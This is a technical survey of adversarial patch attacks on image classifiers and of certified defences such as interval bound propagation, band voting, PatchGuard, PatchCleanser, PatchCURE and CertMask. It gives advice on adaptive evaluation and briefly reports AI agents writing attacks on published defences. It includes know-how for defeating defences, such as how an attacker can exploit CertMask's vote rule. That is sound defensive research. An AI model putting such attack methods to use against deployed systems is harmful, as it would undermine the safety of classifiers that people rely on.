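*Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence does not make a classifier more robust if it only slows an attack, say from one second to ten, and the attack still succeeds just as often. This applies especially to universal perturbations and reusable patches, which the attacker has to compute only once.

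The effort an attack takes matters more if the attacker has to repeat it for every picture or risks exposure with every attempt. Ali and colleagues gave DazzlePatch 5,000 queries instead of 700 against AdvQDet with random cropping, and adapted the attack to the cropping. Its success rate in a single run rose only from 11% to 17%, and about one query in six still raised an alarm. An operator who blocks accounts after a few alarms could stop most attackers of this kind, at least until they open new accounts.

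Adaptive attacks also used to require expertise. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that they could not be automated, because the best automatic tool had only partly broken two defences that their own attacks had broken completely. Language models have since weakened that argument. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the code of 51 real defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 11, meaning it reduced their accuracy to less than half its clean level. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, so some failures were due more to old code than to strong defences.

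The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences. These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Defenders therefore can't count for much longer on a shortage of experts who can break their defences.

### What a good evaluation includes

The defender should first state exactly what the defence achieves, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with a given limit, and release the code and trained network so that others can check. The main test should then attack the complete defence, including any filter or detector. Testing against earlier adaptive attacks is only a preliminary check, because one can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack.

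An adaptive attack needs a well-chosen objective. Against the defence with one detector per class, its creators used an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although it only had to fool the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. This wasted part of the permitted change. A better objective is one where any increase makes the attack more likely to succeed. Aiming at each wrong label in turn is often the simplest way to achieve this.

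The search should continue until extra steps and new starts stop helping. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists several signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.
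- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit at all.

For patches, the last check means letting the patch cover the whole image. The attacker can then replace the image with one from another class, so if the attack still fails, its search method must be poor.

Testers should also try different attacks and use the most effective one for each image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on five of ten images and another fools it on the other five. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to zero. An attacker who has to use one universal pattern can't choose per image, so in that case the tester should report accuracy under the most effective single pattern.

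A patch evaluation should vary the position, size and number of patches. If the defence raises alarms, the tester should report its false alarm rate on clean images, and count an attack as successful only if it causes an error without an alarm on the same image. Ali and colleagues add that tests of query tracking should include restarts and several limits on the size of the change to the image. If the defender alters the defence after seeing the results, the tester has to redo the adaptive attack against the new version.

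## Guarantees by bounding how much of the evidence a patch can reach

After breaking two patch filters, Chiang and colleagues produced the first certified defence against patches. Their method and the voting methods that followed limit how much a patch can change inside the classifier, then check that the evidence from the rest of the image still outweighs that change.

### What a certificate proves

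A certificate is the result of a check on one labelled image. The check succeeds only if it proves that

k(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

where, as before, y is the correct label, k(x′) the classifier's label for x′, and A(x) the set of images that the attacker can make from x. The program that runs the check, called a verifier, doesn't try out patches. It computes a limit that no patch can exceed, such as the smallest lead that the correct class could have over any other class. If the correct class is still ahead in this worst case, the image gets a certificate.

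The limit doesn't have to be exact, but it must never overestimate the lead, or the verifier could certify an image whose predicted class an attacker can change.

In ordinary use, nobody knows the correct label, and the picture may already contain a patch. The check is still useful because if one picture is a patched version of another, the reverse is also true. If the verifier proves that no patch could change the label of the camera's picture, the proof also covers the unpatched picture, which would have received the same label. An attacker therefore can't use a patch to get a certificate for a new label, although the classifier may still be wrong about both pictures.

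### Carrying bounds through the network

Chiang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, an existing method for faint perturbations that works with ranges instead of single values. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch ranges from 0 to 1, which covers all valid values, and each pixel outside is fixed at its actual value. The verifier then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take.

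Most layers compute weighted sums of the form z = Wx + b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

W(l + u)/2 + b − |W|(u − l)/2 and W(l + u)/2 + b + |W|(u − l)/2

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The shared part is the output when every input is at the middle of its range. The last term is the furthest the output can move from there, which happens when every input goes to whichever end pushes the output the same way. Networks often follow such a layer with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the range.

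A made-up network with two pixels and two neurons illustrates the calculation. Pixel a is outside the patch and has the value 0.5, while pixel p is inside the patch. The first neuron outputs the score for the correct class, and the second outputs the score for the other class.

| Neuron | Output at the middle | Furthest movement | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + p | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
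| a − p | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The correct class scores at least 1 and the other at most 0.5, so no value of p can change the label.

If the second neuron computed a + p instead, its range would be 0.5 to 1.5. This overlaps with the first neuron's range, so the verifier would not issue a certificate, even though the first output would be 0.5 higher than the second for every value of p. This happens because the verifier compares the first neuron's lowest value, which needs p = 0, with the second neuron's highest, which needs p = 1.

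Such errors can build up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to be easy to certify, by computing the training loss from the verifier's worst-case leads instead of the actual scores. They started with ranges of zero width and widened them gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

The verifier has to repeat the calculation for every patch position and keep the worst result. A 5×5-pixel patch can take 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. Training the largest network on all of them at every step would have taken almost 15 days, so the researchers trained it on a few positions per image. They picked these at random or used a second network to predict where the lead would be smallest. The certificates are still valid because the final check covers every position.

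On MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the method certified 91.6% of images against a 2×2 patch, with a clean accuracy of 98.5%. The large network certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same design with ordinary training.

A certified accuracy of 30.3% is low, but the filters did worse. On smaller CIFAR-10 networks, interval bound propagation gave an average certified accuracy of 24.9% against a 5×5 patch, whereas watermarking and smoothing had kept only 15.6% and 0.5% accuracy under adaptive attack. An actual attack reduced the certified networks' accuracy to 29.1%, close to the guaranteed 24.9%, so the bounds were fairly tight.

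Chiang and colleagues did not extend the defence to ImageNet and judged that, in its current form, it was "unlikely to scale" to that dataset. A patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture has about 48 times as many possible positions as in the CIFAR-10 test, and each position needs its own pass through a much larger network. Clean accuracy had also fallen by almost half on a task with only ten classes.

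### Votes from narrow bands

In an ordinary network a patch can affect almost every neuron, and interval bound propagation tries to prove that the effect is small. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, instead split the decision into many votes, most of which the patch cannot affect. The classifier works as follows:

1. Keep one vertical band of the picture, s pixels wide, and blank out the rest.
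2. Run a base classifier, trained on such bands, on the result. It votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can also vote for several classes or for none.
3. Repeat this for every position of the band, wrapping around at the edge. A picture w pixels wide gives w bands.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

The certificate comes from counting the bands that a patch can touch. Suppose the patch covers the m columns from i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column j covers columns j to j + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch only if j lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. The patch can therefore touch m + s − 1 bands. The other bands contain only original pixels, so the attacker can't change their votes.

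In each band that the patch touches, the attacker can at most remove a vote for the leading class and add one for a rival, which narrows the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if

n_c − n_c′ > 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c′

where n_c is the number of votes for the leading class c. An exact tie is also safe if the classifier's rule for breaking ties favours c.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and gives 32 bands. If the patch is 5 pixels wide and each band is 4 pixels wide, the patch touches at most 8 bands, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If 25 bands vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the lead is 18, and the worst attack leaves "cat" ahead by 17 to 15. If the votes are 24 and 8, the attacker can force a tie. The leading class needs fewer votes if the other votes are split among several classes. When each band casts one vote, 19 votes are enough as long as no other class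 has more than two.

The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so any network will work. The same votes determine the label and certify it.

The defence's name comes from an earlier method by the same researchers for attacks on scattered pixels. That method classified the image from randomly chosen pixels, which works poorly against a patch. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, whereas a 2×2 block overlaps the patch in 25% of its positions. There are also too many sets of pixels to try them all, so the earlier method had to estimate the votes from a sample. There are few enough bands to count every vote. On CIFAR-10, exact counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

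Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5×5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Both figures were much higher than those for interval bound propagation. On MNIST, their certified accuracy was 52.4%, lower than that method's 60.4%. Without the voting threshold, which lets the base classifier abstain, their best certified accuracy on MNIST was only about 22%, because many bands of a digit image are completely black and carry no information.

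The method was also the first of the two to work on ImageNet, where it certified 13.9% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, with 44.6% clean accuracy. The certified figure is about the same as the 14% accuracy that local gradient smoothing retained under adaptive attack. Local gradient smoothing has much higher clean accuracy, but only the certified figure is guaranteed to hold against stronger attacks.

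The vote count does not protect against universal perturbations, because a change to the whole picture affects every band. When Levine and Feizi attacked their classifier with faint whole-image changes tailored to each image, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Capping or discarding local evidence

De-randomized smoothing must run a network once for every band. It takes less computation to use a single network whose internal features each have a small receptive field. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) explains why this helps by examining how patches defeat ResNet-50.

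A small patch can influence most of the network's final features because each has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole picture. When the researchers attacked ImageNet images with a patch covering 3% of the picture, the share of local features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. The network also averages its local features, so a few very large values can outweigh all the others.

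BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, solves the first problem by replacing many of the network's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which shrinks the receptive field to 33, 17 or 9 pixels across, depending on the version. For each class, the network produces a grid of scores, one for each small region of the picture, and averages them.

Clipped BagNet also solves the second problem by passing each local score u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of 6,000 still counts for no more than 1. If the patch reaches k regions, it can at worst give the correct class −1 and a rival 1 in each, which puts the rival ahead by 2k across those regions. The label is safe if the correct class leads every rival by a total of more than 2k in the other regions.

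PatchGuard discards suspicious evidence instead of capping it. It does the following for each class:

1. Set negative local scores to zero.
2. Slide a window over the grid and find the position where the scores add up to the most. The window is as large as the largest area of the grid that a patch can affect.
3. Discard the scores in that window and add up the rest.

The defence then returns the class with the highest remaining total. For a patch 32 pixels wide and receptive fields of 17 pixels spaced 8 pixels apart, the window is (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 scores wide. BagNet's grid is 26 by 26, so the defence discards about 5% of it.

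In the proof, let t be a wrong class's total score outside the area the patch can affect, and e its total inside, which the attacker can make as large as they like. The defence discards the window with the highest total, and the patch's area is one of the windows it considers, so the discarded total is at least e. The remaining score is therefore at most t + e − e = t, which the attacker cannot change.

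The attacker can hurt the correct class most by reducing every score under the patch to zero. The defence then discards a second area, which contains genuine evidence. The defence certifies the image if, for every patch position, the correct class still has more evidence left than any wrong class could have.

Suppose the patch reaches one of five regions. The correct class has local scores of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, and a wrong class scores 1 in each region. The attacker puts the patch on the first region, where the correct class now scores 0 and the wrong class 1,000. An ordinary network would add up the scores and choose the wrong class by 1,004 to 15. PatchGuard discards the 1,000 from the wrong class and one of the 4s from the correct class, so the correct class wins by 11 to 4.

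Xiang and colleagues compared the three defences on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |

The PatchGuard paper suggests that its method did better than de-randomized smoothing because it uses the fact that all the corrupted features lie next to each other, whereas smoothing counts votes without considering where they came from. PatchGuard's training also used the worst-case scores from the proof, while clipped BagNet used ordinary training.

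PatchGuard discards a window even when nobody has attacked the picture, but on a ten-class subset of ImageNet this lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point. A more serious limitation is that the defender has to choose the window size in advance, and the basic proof fails for any patch larger than the window was designed for. Choosing too large a window certifies only slightly fewer images. Against 1% patches on the same ten classes, a window designed for that size certified 89.0% of images, and one designed for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0%.

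### Training for the vote and counting it more precisely

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduced BagCert, which combines small receptive fields with voting. In a single pass, the network casts a yes-or-no vote on each class for every small region of the image. Training directly increases the correct class's lead, up to a set margin. A yes-or-no vote has no useful gradient, so Metzen and Yatsura used a smooth approximation in the backward pass, as adaptive attackers do with filters.

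BagCert also counts votes more precisely. The rule that the lead must be more than twice the number of affected votes assumes that all of those votes originally went to the correct class. Some may have gone to the rival already, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those. BagCert therefore checks each patch position separately, leaving out the votes that the patch can affect and requiring the lead among the rest to exceed the number left out.

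In one example, the correct class leads by 5 votes and the patch can affect three regions. The older rule requires a lead of more than 6, so it does not certify the prediction. But the three regions contribute only 1 to the lead. Without them the correct class leads by 4, and if all three votes go to the rival it still leads by 1, so the patch cannot change the label. On the same networks, this way of counting raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet.

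On CIFAR-10, BagCert had a clean accuracy of 86% and certified 60% of images against a 5×5 patch. Checking all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds. De-randomized smoothing took 788 seconds with square blocks and 28 seconds with vertical bands. Metzen and Yatsura do not regard the band version as a general defence, because a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 bands.

### Why narrow views cost accuracy

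Most of the accuracy PatchGuard loses is due to the small receptive field. A region 17 pixels across may show fur without showing which of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds it belongs to. On clean ImageNet images, ResNet-50 is 76.1% accurate and BagNet 56.5%, and adding PatchGuard's masking to BagNet lowers its accuracy only to 54.6%.

Wider views are more informative, but a patch touches more of them. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on a validation set of MNIST digits, using a 5×5 patch and 28 bands per image.

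| Band width (pixels) | Bands the patch can touch | Lead must exceed | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 93.2 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 96.8 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 18 | 98.3 | 25.7 |
| 9 | 13 | 26 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

With bands 9 pixels wide, the classifier was nearly always right, but a certificate required an almost unanimous vote. To improve both accuracy and certified accuracy, a defender needs a base classifier that classifies images more accurately from a narrow band.

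### Vision transformers as voters

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the bands and the vote count but used a vision transformer as the base classifier instead of a convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information over short distances at each layer, so it has to process many blank pixels before it can connect distant parts of a band. A vision transformer divides the image into squares, and even distant squares can exchange information from the first layer. The software also records each square's position, so it can drop the completely blank squares before processing.

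The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. ViT-S is about the same size as ResNet-50, and ViT-B is roughly three times as large. The last column gives the time to classify 1,024 pictures.

| Base classifier | Band width (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
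| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

An undefended ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds. Dropping the blank squares made the transformers much faster but hardly affected their accuracy. They were more accurate because they were better at classifying mostly hidden pictures. The ResNet-50 figures are also higher than those of Levine and Feizi, because Salman and colleagues stopped training before the network overfitted to the bands.

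Wider bands hardly reduced certified accuracy here, unlike on MNIST. Widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels lets the patch touch 68 of the 224 bands instead of 50, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes instead of 100. The votes evidently became reliable enough to make up for this. On CIFAR-10, however, Salman and colleagues found a steep trade-off.

A later design, ECViT, comes close to the clean accuracy of an undefended network. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) restricted the exchange of information to squares within the same band, which lets the network process several bands in one pass. They also trained it in three stages to reconstruct the contents of blanked areas. In the first stage, it received about 60% of the picture and had to reconstruct all of it. In the last, it received a single band and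 had to reconstruct the area around it, about 30% of the picture.

With bands 37 pixels wide, ECViT reached a clean accuracy of 78.6% on ImageNet and certified 41.7% of images against a 2% patch. Salman and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% for an undefended ViT-B, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by only about three percentage points, whereas PatchGuard lowers it by more than 20 relative to ResNet-50. Li, Zhang and Xie (2022) also used vision transformers in *VIP* and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by about another 2% at every patch size they tested.

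It is less clear how much of this progress is due to transformers themselves. Using an ordinary ViT-S, Chen and colleagues certified 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a 4×4 patch, less than the 56.2% for de-randomized smoothing with a convolutional network. Salman and colleagues certified 63.8% with a ViT-S, so training details seem to matter about as much as the choice of network.

Even ECViT leaves a large gap between clean and certified accuracy, classifying about 37% of ImageNet images correctly without being able to guarantee the label. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), methods that mask parts of the image, as *PatchCleanser* does, have since overtaken voting in certifying a classifier's top label.

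## Recovering the right label by masking the image twice

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, masks the area containing the patch and gives the rest of the image to an ordinary classifier. This avoids the narrow views of the image that made earlier certified defences less accurate. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence uses a covering mask set, in which at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

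### Why one round of masks is not enough

The defender makes one copy of the picture for each mask, blanks out the masked area, and classifies every copy. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the classifier can still recognise it with part of the picture missing. If nobody has attacked the picture, every copy gets the label "dog". If there is a patch, the copy whose mask hides it still gets the label "dog", because none of the attacker's pixels remain. At least part of the patch is visible in the other copies, so the attacker may be able to choose their labels.

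The masks that Xiang and colleagues use on ImageNet produce 36 masked copies of the image, and usually only one is free of the patch. The attacker could therefore win a majority vote by 35 to 1. Trusting the one copy whose label differs would also be unsafe, because the attacker could leave 35 copies labelled "dog" and change only one to "cat".

No other way of counting the labels solves the problem. Suppose the copy with mask A gets the label "dog" and the other 35 get "cat". The picture could be of a dog, with a patch under mask A that changes the label of every copy in which it is visible, or of a cat, with a patch under mask B that changes only the label of the copy with mask A. Any rule that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

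### The three exits

PatchCleanser tells the two cases apart by adding a second mask:

1. Classify one copy of the picture for each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set to it in turn, and classify the results. If all of these labels agree, return that label.
3. If step 2 returns nothing, return the most common label from step 1.

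In the picture of the dog, mask A already hides the patch. A second mask only removes a little more of a clean picture, so every label in step 2 is "dog", and PatchCleanser returns "dog".

In the picture of the cat, mask A leaves the patch visible, and the label is still "dog". Adding mask B hides the patch and changes the label back to "cat". The labels in step 2 disagree, so PatchCleanser rejects "dog" and returns "cat" in step 3.

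### The proof

The guarantee applies to a picture if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks:

k(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M

Here x is the clean picture, M is the covering mask set, and k and y are as before. Each mask is a grid with zeros where it hides the picture and ones elsewhere. The two masks may be the same, so the label must also be correct under each mask alone. Xiang and colleagues call this condition two-mask correctness.

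If the condition holds for the clean picture, PatchCleanser returns y for every patched version of it. The proof shows that a wrong label cannot leave through any of the three exits:

- **Agreement.** At least one mask hides the patch, and what remains is the clean picture with one mask, which the classifier labels y. If all the labels agree, they must therefore agree on y.
- **A confirmed minority label.** Suppose a minority label is wrong. One of the second masks hides the patch, which leaves the clean picture with two masks, and the classifier labels it y. The labels in step 2 therefore disagree, and PatchCleanser rejects the wrong label.
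- **The most common label.** Suppose the most common label is wrong. The mask that hides the patch gave y, so it is one of the masks that step 2 examines. Every second mask then also gives y, so PatchCleanser would have returned y before reaching step 3.

Like any certificate, this one holds against adaptive attackers. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a defender can use PatchCleanser with any network and later replace that network with a better one.

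### Laying out the masks

A defender can use a few large masks or many small ones. Let n be the width of the image, p the width of the patch and q the number of mask positions along each axis. The distance s between neighbouring masks and the width w of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/q⌉ and w = p + s − 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The patch can start at n − p + 1 different pixels along an axis, and each mask has to deal with s of them. A mask of width w hides any patch that starts at the mask's own left edge or up to s − 1 pixels further right.

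On ImageNet, the image is 224 pixels wide and a 2% patch is 32 pixels wide, so the patch can start at any of 193 pixels along each axis. With six mask positions per axis, the stride s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask width w is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved left from 165 to fit inside the image. The mask at 0 hides every patch that starts between 0 and 32, the mask at 33 hides those that start between 33 and 65, and so on.

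Using the same positions vertically gives 36 square masks, each covering about 8% of the picture. To certify an image, the verifier has to check all 36 single masks and all 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks, 666 checks in total.

### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with three networks against a patch covering 2% of the image. One of the networks, ResMLP, uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

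| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet | 82.3 | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 53.8 |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point because it returns a minority label only if the classifier gives that label under every mask in the second round, which rarely happens with a wrong label on a clean image. With the vision transformer, its certified accuracy was more than twice PatchGuard's 26.0% and about 20 points above ECViT's 41.7%. It was also higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy of 54.6%.

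Part of PatchCleanser's lead over PatchGuard comes from better networks, but the method's main advantage is that it can use them. The vision transformer had also been trained on more images than the standard ImageNet set contains. This extra training seems to have mattered little, since a later test without it gave 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy is still almost 22 points below clean accuracy. An image can't be certified if even one of the 666 labels is wrong, and two masks can hide up to 16% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, since a mask can completely cover a small one. It also varied greatly between classes. The defence certified every test image of hamsters but only 4% of those of screens and of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed.

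Many of the uncertified images may really be vulnerable. The researchers attacked the undefended vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet test images, then ran PatchCleanser on the patched images. Accuracy was 77.2% when the attack used one patch position and 100 steps, and 69.9% when it used ten positions and 200 steps. Certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%, so the true robust accuracy must lie between 63.6% and 69.9%. The attack was not adapted to PatchCleanser, and one that was could lower the upper figure.

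### What speed costs

When all the first-round labels agree, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times instead of once. On the researchers' hardware, an undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per picture. The most accurate version of PatchCleanser took 672.4 milliseconds, about 40 times as long. De-randomized smoothing took 4,740 milliseconds, and PatchGuard took 44.2.

Using fewer masks saves time but requires larger masks. The table compares the slowest and fastest settings. Its certified figure differs slightly from the one above because it was measured on 5,000 ImageNet images.

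| | 36 masks | 4 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each mask (pixels) | 64 | 128 |
| Most of the picture two masks can hide | 16% | 63% |
| Clean accuracy | 83.8% | 82.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 62.2% | 44.3% |
| Time per picture | 672.4 ms | 78.8 ms |

The faster setting lowers certified accuracy by 18 points but clean accuracy by only one. The certificate requires a correct label under every pair of masks, and large masks often hide the object. On a clean picture, a few wrong labels matter little because the defence can still return the most common label. Classifying the masked copies in parallel on several processors also saves time, without losing accuracy.

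A patch can slow PatchCleanser down by causing many disagreements, each of which requires another set of second masks. Xiang and colleagues therefore describe a faster second round, called challenger masking, in which the defender compares two masks with different labels, the current candidate and a challenger, by applying both together. If the resulting prediction matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the new candidate. Otherwise, the defender discards the challenger. This continues until only one label is left.

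If the picture meets the two-mask condition, the mask that hides the patch is never removed, because every pair that includes it gives the correct label. Each contest removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 contests and 71 classifier runs in total. Certified accuracy is the same because the condition is the same. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label can be accepted after a single contest, without being checked against all the second masks.

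### Training the classifier to cope with masks

PatchCleanser does not require special training, but its certificates depend on the classifier giving the right label when much of the picture is missing. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks further on pictures with two randomly placed blank squares, each 128 pixels wide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies the same principle to German road signs. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent against patches covering 2% of the picture on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other collections.

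| Images and network | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 39.4 | 78.8 |
| House numbers, ResNet | 0.9 | 65.3 |
| Road signs, convolutional network | 1.7 | 53.5 |
| Road signs, ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 60.0 |

The vision transformer gained least, probably because it was already good at classifying partly hidden pictures. On road signs and house numbers, PatchCleanser was almost useless without mask training. A mask can easily hide the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so a network must be trained to use what is still visible.

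On road signs, adding PatchCleanser without mask training slightly lowered accuracy under an actual patch attack, from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. Mask training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, by 0.6 points for one network and 2.4 for the other. These results come from 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, with each network trained only once.

Random masks are often easy to cope with, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the masks that cause the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, with masks in place of attacks. Trying all 666 combinations for every training image would take far too long, so they narrowed the search:

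1. Try nine large masks and keep the one that raises the loss most.
2. Try the four smaller masks that together cover the same area, and keep the worst.
3. With that small mask in place, repeat both steps to find a second mask.

This requires running the classifier 26 times per image. The network then trains on two versions of the image, one with large masks and one with small ones.

With 36 masks and a vision transformer, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.2% to 63.1% for 2% patches and from 58.1% to 62.3% for 3% patches. For 1% patches, it rose only from 65.2% to 65.6%. Clean accuracy fell by just over one point, from 83.2% to 82.0% in the 2% test, so at that size the gain in certified accuracy was only slightly larger than the loss in clean accuracy.

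A more thorough search would probably not help much. Saha and colleagues compared their shortcut with an exhaustive search on a ResNet, using nine masks and 3% patches. Certified accuracy was 51.2% with the shortcut, 51.6% with the exhaustive search, and 45.1% with masks chosen at random from the same set.

Unlike adversarial training, mask training is followed by a test that can't miss a weakness, because the number of masks is limited and the test checks every pair. Poor training leads to fewer certificates, but they are still valid.

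### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for each mask. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by masking the features that the network's early layers produce, rather than the image itself. The early layers then run only once, and only the later layers run again for each mask.

For this to work, the early layers must not let the patch affect all the features. In one version, the researchers restricted attention in these layers to vertical strips 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two of the seven strips, so masking the features from those strips removes everything the patch has affected. The later layers combine information from the whole picture as usual. PatchCleanser's proof still applies, with masked features in place of masked pixels.

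The defender decides how many of the transformer's 12 attention layers run before the masks are applied. If all 12 do, only a simple final step must be repeated, and the defence is almost as fast as an undefended network. The table gives results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, all measured on the same graphics processor.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Pictures per second |
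|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, masks before the first layer | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 9 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

The fastest version processes about 90 times as many images per second as the most robust version of PatchCleanser, but its certified accuracy is 17 points lower. It still certifies slightly more images than ECViT, which processed about two images per second.

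Most of the lost certified accuracy seems to come from the shape of the masks. PatchCURE's certified accuracy is already down to 47.8% when strip-shaped masks go directly over the picture, before any layer has restricted attention. Moving the masks through all 12 layers lowers it by only another 3.6 points. Using small square blocks instead of strips, with the masks placed before the first layer, raised certified accuracy to 61.6%, but the defence processed only two pictures per second.

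With narrower strips, 16 pixels wide, the patch can touch at most three out of 14, a smaller share of the picture than with the wider strips. The fastest version's certified accuracy rose about three points to 47.1%, but its clean accuracy fell two points to 76.3%.

### CertMask's single round

*CertMask*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. The defence uses only one round of masks, and its certified accuracy would be a large improvement on PatchCleanser's 62.1%. However, the published argument does not establish that the defence recovers the correct label on 75.5% of images under every attack.

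CertMask uses enough masks to hide every possible patch several times over. In the main tests the number is six, and the defence then chooses a label as follows:

1. If all the masked copies get the same label, return it.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most common label.

The second step makes sense if the attacker changes the label of every copy in which the patch is visible. The six copies without the patch then keep the correct label, and the defence can recognise them because there are exactly six. But an attacker who knows the rule can avoid leaving exactly six copies with the correct label.

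For a 2% patch, CertMask uses masks 48 pixels wide, and its formula gives 42 positions along one axis and 28 along the other, or 1,176 masks. Suppose the picture shows a dog, the classifier labels it correctly under every single mask, and exactly six masks hide the patch. The table shows what the rule returns for three possible patches.

| Effect of the patch | Copies labelled "dog" | Copies labelled "cat" | Label returned |
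|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every copy in which it is visible | 6 | 1,170 | Dog |
| Leaves one of those copies unchanged | 7 | 1,169 | Cat |
| Changes only six copies | 1,170 | 6 | Cat |

In the second row, the attacker succeeds by fooling the classifier slightly less often, because no label then appears exactly six times and the rule returns the most common one. In the third row, the wrong label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns it even though the correct label appears 1,170 times.

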